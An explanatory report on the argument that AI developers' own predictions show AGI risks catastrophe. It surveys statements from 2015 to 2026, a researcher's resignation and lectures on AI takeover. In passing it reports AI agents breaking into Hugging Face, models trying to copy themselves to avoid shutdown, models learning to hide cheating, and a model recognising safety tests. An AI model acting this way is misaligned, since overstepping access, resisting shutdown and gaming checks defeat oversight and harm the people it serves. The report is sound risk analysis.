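# Why AI developers' own predictions are used to argue that building artificial general intelligence risks catastrophe

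## What the argument claims

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few other companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches or exceeds capable people at most intellectual work. Some of their executives and researchers say publicly that this kind of AI could kill or disempower most of humanity, and that nobody yet knows how to control it. In September 2026, it became a matter of wide public debate why companies build something that some of their own staff say could kill everyone.

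Safety researchers, who work to find or reduce the dangers of advanced AI, treat developers' own statements as evidence that the work is dangerous. They base this argument on developers' reasons for carrying on, none of which is a denial of the danger. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives three: some developers think the benefits outweigh the risk, some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and each company expects a less careful rival to get there first if it slows down. The occasion for the argument was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose parting post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him.

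### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. The Week's *AI*, a 2023 explainer, described it as AI that can outperform humans on almost every task, which is a higher standard than matching capable people at most tasks. A system that did the work of an accountant, a programmer and a legal researcher about as well as good human professionals would nearly meet the lower standard but still be far from the higher one.

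Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working at machine speed and coordinating flawlessly. Newspapers often treat superintelligence and artificial general intelligence as the same thing, as the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) does. The difference matters because a machine about as good as a competent professional could not obviously overpower anybody, and the most serious warnings concern far more capable systems.

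Some critics doubt that the idea of greater-than-human intelligence is meaningful. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted at length in Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated upwards. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument only requires such increases to continue past the human level. That seems enough to show that the idea is meaningful. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's point about experiment, since a very intelligent system may still have to wait for laboratory results.

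Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on sound principles when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives an example from his own company. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on computers with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not try to trick people, but they crossed other boundaries that their training in other settings should have taught them to respect.

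Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says the industry has not reached that point and may never do so. In one internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still chose the task and the measure of success, so the test covers only part of the loop. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2026), its agents also relied on people, with at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks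 they completed successfully.

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of civilisation, from mass death to a permanent loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. When Amodei published a long essay on the risks in January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up his fear as "civilization-level damage". A catastrophe can also happen without violence. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* includes "enfeeblement", in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer direct their own future. Many serious harms are too small to count. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe in this sense only if it brought down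 something much larger, such as the supply of power and food.

### Three routes to harm

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, where a person or a state uses a capable AI to do something terrible. The Los Angeles Times article describes how Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. It also cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, which found that AI could not at present cause nuclear weapons to be used, because of the safeguards in command systems, but that this could change if AI models became part of the decision-making chain. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist prominent in AI safety, told AFP that misuse is the larger risk for the next year or two and that fears of extinction do not concern current systems.

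Developers could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. They train it to pursue some goal, and either the training instils a slightly different goal or the intended one leaves out things that people care about. A good plan for almost any goal includes keeping the system running, so people who might switch it off or retrain it become an obstacle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper clip maximiser is an extreme thought experiment in which an advanced AI, told to make as many paper clips as possible, turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The Hindustan Times article mentions laboratory research in which models took steps to avoid shutdown, such as trying to copy themselves to another server. Such attempts are far from success outside a laboratory, but the fear is about later systems that would be much better at avoiding shutdown.

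The remaining route is self-improvement that moves too fast for people to oversee. It is perhaps a reason to expect loss of control sooner rather than a separate kind of harm. People need time to test a model and work out why it misbehaves. If AI systems do most of the research, the next generation could arrive before anyone has understood the last one. Amodei thinks that the process, if nobody checks it, could move faster than people's ability to understand and control these systems. Anthropic's own document says only that it "might" increase the risk.

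In practice, misuse may turn into loss of control. Pachocki expects that an agent trained for malicious work will tend to go beyond what its operator wanted.

### The argument in five steps

With the terms in place, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers aim to build AGI and expect to have it within years.
2. They base this expectation on measured trends.
3. They say that such systems could cause a catastrophe, and that no reliable method of controlling them yet exists.
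4. They are well placed to know, and the admission appears to run against their own interest.
5. So the work is a serious catastrophic risk.

This is an argument from testimony, which gives outsiders a reason to believe there is a risk without having to follow the technical case. Its conclusion is therefore only that the risk is serious, not that disaster is likely or that a particular response is needed. Axios compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why even a fairly low probability would be intolerable. But it makes the estimate seem better founded than it is, because an aircraft engineer can draw on crash records and stress tests, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

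AI developers' expectation of AGI within years is easy to document. The Dwarkesh Podcast summarises Amodei's view as being that we are "just a few years" from what he calls a country of geniuses, and in the same interview he said that the underlying exponential had gone about as he expected. Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. Among the trends behind such statements, Anthropic lists first the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. By its account, that length rose for Claude models from about an hour and a half to 12 hours in a year, which is a doubling about every four months.

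The trend only describes the past, so the forecast has to assume that it will continue. Anthropic describes a future in which the curve flattens for lack of chips, energy or new ideas, but considers this unlikely. The argument also needs a link between the measured trend and the feared capability, because a model that completes longer software tasks is not necessarily able to overpower anyone. The usual link is recursive self-improvement, in which systems good enough at software and research would build systems that are good at everything else. Pachocki, however, thinks AI becomes very dangerous once it surpasses *enough* human abilities, even if it does not match all of them.

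People on both sides overstate the claim about control. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to Axios, Hubinger said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects a permanent loss of control if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. These statements are about what exists now, and none of them rules out that a method will arrive in time. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes safe AI is possible. A reader could therefore accept every premise and still think the risk manageable. How manageable it is depends on whether work on control keeps up with the systems it is meant for,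 and Pachocki is not confident that it will.

### Sincerity, competence and truth

Much of the public debate fails to separate whether the speakers believe what they say, whether they are competent to judge it, and whether it is true. Evidence on one of these questions often does little to answer the others. Proof that warnings help to sell shares would cast doubt on the speakers' sincerity, but it would not change how great the danger is. Likewise, a researcher who gives up a fortune to deliver a warning has shown that he believes it, but he could still be wrong.

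The fourth premise relies on the rule of thumb that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Companies do not normally tell customers that their product may kill them. The premise includes the word "appears" because people dispute whether the admission really is damaging. Some sceptics told AFP that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth a large investment. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that the leaders who issue these warnings were issuing the same ones before they had AI companies, and that experts with no company ties are just as worried. This rules out the theory that marketing departments invented the warnings, but commercial interest may still shape when and how they appear. Coxon, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), wrote that executives instead tone down their language for the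 press to sound sensible.

Developers know better than anyone what their unreleased models do and where their control methods fail, but they have no comparable expertise in how an epidemic spreads or how a nuclear command system responds to a false alarm. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adopts an argument from Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it will happen. A Washington Post editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, goes further and denies that they have "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become".

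These objections weaken the developers' predictions of catastrophe more than their reports that they cannot reliably control their own products. A company can report that lack of control without any expertise in virology, but it needs some to say that the result could be the death of everyone. Russell replies that chimpanzees could not have listed the ways in which humans might wipe them out, so the lack of a detailed scenario proves little. That is a fair point, but if nobody can specify how the catastrophe would happen, nobody can check the claim either, and people again have to trust the developers.

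AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that forecasters are sincere, but argues that a stated probability carries no authority unless some tested method produced it, and that no such method exists for extinction by AI. One can also believe in the danger while disregarding the companies altogether. Astral Codex Ten cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Those respondents lack the insiders' view of unreleased models, but they also have less of a commercial stake. Their answers are still opinions, and stronger evidence has to come from the systems themselves and from whether earlier predictions about them came true.

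### Four positions

Alarmed researchers, including Coxon, Hubinger and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, think the chance of extinction is far too high to accept. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports Nanda's estimate of the danger. Leaders who warn of the danger while building the technology, of whom Amodei is the most explicit, believe the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so careful developers should stay at the front and slow down without stopping. Those who want a halt think nobody should build superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning it. Sceptics reject one or more of the premises. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and useful for recruitment.

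Some people hold views from more than one of these groups. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but finds his account of the laboratories plausible and disconcerting. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, shares Amodei's fear of the technology but complains that Amodei never really argues for his claim that careful work can make the risk small.

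## What the developers have predicted since 2015

People who retell AI developers' warnings often combine three separate claims: that AI of a certain power will arrive by a certain date, that it could do enormous harm, and that nobody yet knows how to control it. A developer can make one of these claims without accepting the others, so an argument based on the warnings depends on which claims each developer made. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, wrote about the danger in very strong terms in 2015 but refused to guess a date. In 2026, Amodei gave something like a date and also called humanity's odds good.

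### Altman before OpenAI

Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, when he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* in 2015. OpenAI did not yet exist, according to *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, a repost on the forum LessWrong. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This ranks it above other threats without stating how likely the worst outcome is. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but would probably leave some people alive.

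He argued that a system pursuing some other goal might wipe people out without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands, because it could use the resources they live on. He also thought that a system's own survival would help it reach many goals, and he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted. He wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive the development of such a machine. This was a guess about control, since he had no such system to study.

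Altman would not say when any of this might happen. He wrote that it was hard to have strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away. Self-improving software might make progress look slow and then suddenly very fast, or the change might be so gradual that people barely noticed. He admitted that forty years of work had brought little progress on the parts that seemed hardest, such as learning and creativity. He still expected machine intelligence eventually, mostly because computing had gone from the video game Pong to convincing virtual reality in the same forty years. The post is good evidence that Altman feared AI before he had an AI company, but not that he foresaw the timing.

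Altman made a better-known remark on stage the same year, at a conference held by Airbnb. He said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* recirculated the line about a decade later and noted that the part about companies had come true, at least in their valuations. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reported more of the interview. Altman had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research, and said that if he were Barack Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to such work, so he evidently cared about the danger. Still, the remark is a poor source for a probability because it was delivered with a punchline, and it is stronger than anything in his blog post, where he could choose his words more carefully.

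### The statements of 2023

OpenAI published Altman's next major text, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, under his own name on 24 February 2023. He again gave no date, and he allowed that progress could "hit a wall". He said most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far.

People often quote Altman's promise in the post that OpenAI would operate "as if these risks are existential". In the same sentence, he wrote that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, and that OpenAI would be delighted if they turned out to be right. The promise commits the company to a precaution and does not claim that extinction is likely. Later in the post, he wrote more directly that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do so too.

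He said that OpenAI would need new alignment techniques to control its models as they grew more powerful, and tests to show when the existing techniques were failing. In the meantime, it would release weaker systems first, to avoid having only one chance to get things right, and use AI to help people check the output of more complex models. He also thought developers might eventually have to agree to limit the growth in computing power used for new models.

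The tone had changed a good deal since 2015, when Altman asked whether people could survive the technology. He now described a project with "boundless downside and boundless upside", and said stopping it forever was neither possible nor desirable.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains advanced models, and many others in the field signed a letter in March 2023 seeking a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). Their demand implies that they thought the danger was close enough to act on, though it is not itself a prediction.

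On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the heads of three leading developers among those who signed: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. The Center checked the names by email or personal contact.

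The Center for AI Safety says it kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show publicly how many experts took them seriously. But a sentence that so many people can sign reveals little about what each of them believes. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both have signed it. It predicts no date and does not mention whether anyone can control AI. The press release's headline was bolder than the statement. It described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which makes a claim about priorities sound like a measurement of the risk's size.

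Hassabis signed, as did Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist. Their signatures show that the leaders of a third major developer, besides OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly treated extinction as a risk worth a global effort. Readers can't tell from the signatures when either man expected AGI or how confident he was about controlling it.

Five weeks later, on 5 July 2023, OpenAI made all three claims in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team that would have four years to work out how to control superintelligence. The announcement said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that, although it seemed far off, it "could arrive this decade". It also said: "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI".

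OpenAI gave a technical reason for the admission. The main alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The method works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI expected it to fail for systems much smarter than the people judging them, because those people could not reliably evaluate the answers.

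OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a great deal of computing power. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to evaluate alone. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It was optimistic that a concentrated effort could solve the problem, though it did not promise success. People who quote only the admission leave out that optimism.

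The announcement said that superintelligence could arrive by 2030, not that it probably would. The timeframe was soon reported less precisely. In *What experts make of OpenAI’s efforts to tackle ‘superintelligence’*, Capelouto (2023) described a prediction that AI could become smarter than humans "within the next decade", which adds about three years. He also noted that OpenAI had already called for a superintelligence regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

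### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei's essay of 26 January 2026 runs to about 20,000 words and is the fullest account that the head of any AI developer has given of what he expects and fears. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, avoids the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could do anything a person working remotely can do with a keyboard, screen and internet connection, and it could work for days or weeks without supervision. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment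 through a computer. The computers used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together.

The phrase implies that the danger depends on numbers and speed as well as intelligence. One such genius would be a remarkable colleague, but a government would have to reckon with millions of them acting together as it does with another state.

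To convey the danger, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027. He describes them as "hundreds of times" faster than humans, but has them take only ten actions for every human one. By June his figure for the population was 100 million. These figures are illustrative and not entirely consistent, so they are unsuitable to cite as estimates. His argument does not depend on the exact number.

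He says powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out, with "a decent chance" of the shorter period and "a very strong chance" that it comes within the next few years. His main evidence is the scaling laws, fitted relations between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. If the progress described by these laws continues, which he says is not certain, he thinks it will be only a few years before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He adds that AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic and may be one to two years from building its own successor without help. Unlike Altman's case in 2015, his rests on measurements, though he still relies on his own judgement to get from those measurements to AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners.

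Press coverage dropped much of the hedging. Axios reported Amodei's "strong belief that within a year or two" the world would face the country of geniuses, but in the essay he gave that timing only "a decent chance". The short dates should also be read loosely because Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress had matched his expectations "plus or minus a year or two here and there", a margin as large as a one- or two-year forecast itself.

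### The dangers Amodei lists

The essay sorts the dangers under five headings. The one closest to the traditional fear of extinction is what Amodei calls autonomy risks, where AI systems themselves act against people. He rejects both the view that training AI to obey rules this out and the view that it is bound to happen. People who hold the second view usually argue that power helps with almost any goal, so a model trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power in general. He thinks this argument is too vague to be treated as a proof. It assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

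His own, more modest version of the worry is that models develop odd behaviour for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that models are becoming more capable. For example, training on many stories in which AI rebels might lead a model to predict that it will rebel too. He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", but gives no figure.

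Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks this plays down the central danger. He objects that "autonomy risks" is too mild a name for it, and that Amodei dismisses people who worry more than he does as "quasi-religious" without answering their arguments. He also complains that Amodei's essay treats AI progress as though it would mostly stop at the level of the "country of geniuses". That last objection seems largely right. If AI at that level can build its successors, as Amodei expects, people would eventually have to control those successors, and Amodei says much less about them.

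Amodei's second danger is that people will use AI to cause destruction, above all with biological weapons. He argues that the people who can now release a plague are mostly highly trained, with careers and much to lose, and that very few of them want to kill at random. An AI that could guide an untrained person through each step over weeks or months would give that ability to people who have the motive. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei thinks an immediate attack is unlikely once one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over a few years, with perhaps millions of deaths.

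He worries more about the use of AI to seize power. A government with powerful AI could run an army of drones without needing soldiers who might refuse an order. It could also read all of a population's messages to find dissenters. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, followed by democratic governments, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and then AI companies. He admits that it is awkward to say this about AI companies as the head of one.

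The remaining headings are economic disruption and the indirect effects of very fast change. On economic disruption, he repeats a forecast from 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The indirect effects range from careless alteration of human biology to widespread dependence on AI companions. Most of this would not be a catastrophe in this report's sense, but it might become one if, as he fears, wealth became so concentrated that ordinary citizens lost any influence over government.

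Amodei is more hopeful about control than OpenAI was in 2023. He calls training "more an art than a science" and acknowledges that safety tests have become less reliable, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of them as tests. But he thought it was feasible during 2026 to train Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values that Anthropic uses in training, and that the risks could be overcome if people acted decisively and carefully.

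### What changed by June 2026

In January, Amodei wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, with stricter rules to follow if stronger evidence of danger emerged. By June he thought it had, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "now the risks are clearly here" and that transparency is no longer enough. He proposes that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

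Amodei changed his mind mostly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that in his view showed that leading models pose real risks to computer security and could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. In January he had given cyberattacks much less space than biology, because he thought they were less likely to kill people and defenders had a better chance of keeping up. He now expects that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks may not be far behind. The evidence he calls undeniable therefore concerns the danger he had considered less deadly, while the biological and autonomy risks are still predictions. He adds that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

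His predicted timing barely changed. He writes that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". That is firmer than "a decent chance", but only because the uncertainty is now in the "if". He also thinks a country without powerful AI, or perhaps one just three years behind, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was publicly asking the industry to pace itself.

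| Date | Speaker | Prediction or admission | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 1* | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence; no date | Danger |
| June 2015 | Altman, quoted by Galef | AI will probably end the world, with great companies in the meantime | Danger |
| February 2023 | OpenAI | Will act as if the risks are existential; needs new alignment techniques; no date | Danger; control unsolved |
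| March 2023 | Musk and others, reported by the Los Angeles Times | Developers should pause | Danger, by implication |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and others, for the Center for AI Safety | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Danger |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Superintelligence could arrive this decade and could cause extinction; no method of control exists | Dated capability; danger; control unsolved |
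| January 2026 | Amodei | Decent chance of powerful AI in one to two years, very strong chance within a few; five kinds of danger; training is unreliable but can improve | Dated capability; danger; control partly unsolved |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI likely if scaling holds a year or two longer; cyber risks present, biological and autonomy risks may follow | Dated capability; danger |

### The companies that seldom warn

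Nearly everything in the table comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other large AI companies have mostly not spoken this way. The record varies by company but is fairly clear for Meta. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed its statement. Amodei also attributes to Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, the view that AI trained to obey has no more reason to go rogue than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei disagrees with this view and presents it only as his understanding of what LeCun thinks.

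Senior people at Microsoft have endorsed the claim about danger, although the company, unlike Anthropic, has not made such warnings part of its public identity. The signatories that the Center for AI Safety displays on its website include Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. They also include its co-founder Bill Gates, who signed from his private office. Nobody from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, is on the page. But the page shows only a selection of signatories, so this is weak evidence of what anyone at Nvidia believes.

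An executive who declined to sign the statement might still share the concern but object to the comparison with nuclear war, or just not want to sign open letters. By June 2026 Amodei was saying that some of Anthropic's peers had come to support policies it had long backed, but that it had also become popular in AI circles to treat public fear as a sign that AI needed "better marketing". He rejected that view, saying that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real.

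The contrast weakens the fourth step of the argument from testimony, that developers are well placed to judge the danger. Meta also trains large models, so its leaders have similar knowledge of how such systems behave, but they have not publicly drawn the same conclusion. This would be hard to explain if experience of building AI were enough to establish the danger. The leaders who do warn must therefore be relying partly on something else, such as their expectations about how quickly AI will improve. Outsiders can examine those expectations for themselves.

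## The case made by safety researchers at the laboratories

In September 2026 several employees of AI developers warned publicly, in their own names, that the technology could kill everyone. Their posts were short and gave little argument. Two months later Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave much of the missing reasoning in three public lectures in Toronto.

### Coxon's resignation

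Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from very large amounts of data. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he was a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he arranged to switch from training models to making them safer, but he still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

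He resigned on 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his prediction that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire real power. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

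After three years inside two companies, Coxon was a good witness to what his colleagues believed, and they could easily have contradicted him.

Coxon tried to explain why people with such beliefs carry on. In the Turkish translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said that many people at OpenAI had not really taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them well but carried on for the familiar reason that they trusted nobody else to be responsible. He thought this was an arrogant gamble for a private company, since it makes sense only to someone extraordinarily confident that there is no better option. He was optimistic about coordination between American companies, because warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement on the pace of development more feasible. He was more pessimistic about avoiding a global race, which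 he thought might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

He qualified the accusation in later interviews. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports. He worried that pressure to move fast could lead teams to skip steps in overseeing their models. He was therefore calling the companies irresponsible for racing, not alleging any particular misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could have seen there. According to Zeteo, he told CNN that he was afraid of people using AI to make AI more intelligent, not of today's models.

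### What his colleagues added

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". Coxon's "end of the decade" is only about four years away, so Hubinger confirmed the belief but gave a longer timeframe. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), misses this difference and gives Hubinger's estimate as one for "this decade". Hubinger also defended Anthropic, saying it was trying its best, but he said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

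Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he widened the claim from extinction to "similarly bad outcomes" and said they could come in the next few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, their concern is some evidence of the risk, because they see more of the unreleased models and the company's plans. The pattern could also be partly a selection effect, since people who see the danger as central to their work may stay longer at a company known for worrying about it.

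Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, said that her peers commonly felt as Coxon did. She made a narrower claim about control than Hubinger, saying there was not yet a "viable scientific plan" for the risks of recursively self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but he saw several ways for AI to go badly and thought that, at the current pace, humanity would be lucky to avoid them all. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, responding to the charge that such warnings are marketing, said he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his job there had been to think about how to stop it.

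Amodei, the head of the company Coxon had just left, said that he agreed with him much more than he disagreed, according to paddo.

The replies are good evidence for what Coxon said about his colleagues, because people with experience of three rival developers supported it publicly when it would have been easier to stay silent. It is unclear how common the belief is, since staff who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to post, and several of those who agreed with him do safety work, which attracts worried people. Axios took the warnings seriously after months of conversations with employees, but still called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Appraising them requires knowing the reasons behind them.

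### Christiano's lectures

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method whose limits OpenAI described in 2023. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on a theoretical fallback in case today's alignment methods fail. He gave the Hinton Lectures from 9 to 11 November 2026 in a personal capacity.

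In the transcript *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. Even if nobody died, he would count it as the end of human self-determination.

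Christiano said he had no quantitative model of the risk and no comparable past events to count, so any figure, including his own, was a subjective opinion. He also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. A subheading in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), an account of the lectures, turns this into a prediction that AI will "probably kill most of us". That is a much stronger claim, because the most likely cause of death can still have a probability below one half. Heart disease, for example, is the most common cause of death in the world, but most people die of something else.

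Christiano's reasoning, together with that of the other researchers, has five main steps, and some have much better support than others.

| Step | What supports it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Within a few years there will be vast numbers of AI systems better than people at most work | Recent test results and progress in mathematics | Extrapolation |
| Training rewards cheating, and penalties can teach models to hide it | Behaviour of current models | Evidence |
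| People become less able to check systems as the systems overtake them | Some behaviour of current models, and reasoning about later ones | Evidence and extrapolation |
| A failure in a much more capable system could grow until nobody can reverse it | A scenario built from smaller incidents | Judgement |
| No developer has a plan for superintelligence that it can show will work | Statements by the people who would have to write one | Testimony |

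### From trends to billions of systems

In the second lecture, Christiano projected the progress made since 2018 forward by four years. He arrived at a world with billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He accepted that the current pace cannot last forever, but said there was "really no evidence" that it would slow within those four years.

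His evidence for the recent pace includes a Center for AI Safety test of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and he said the figure was now around 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also said AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade.

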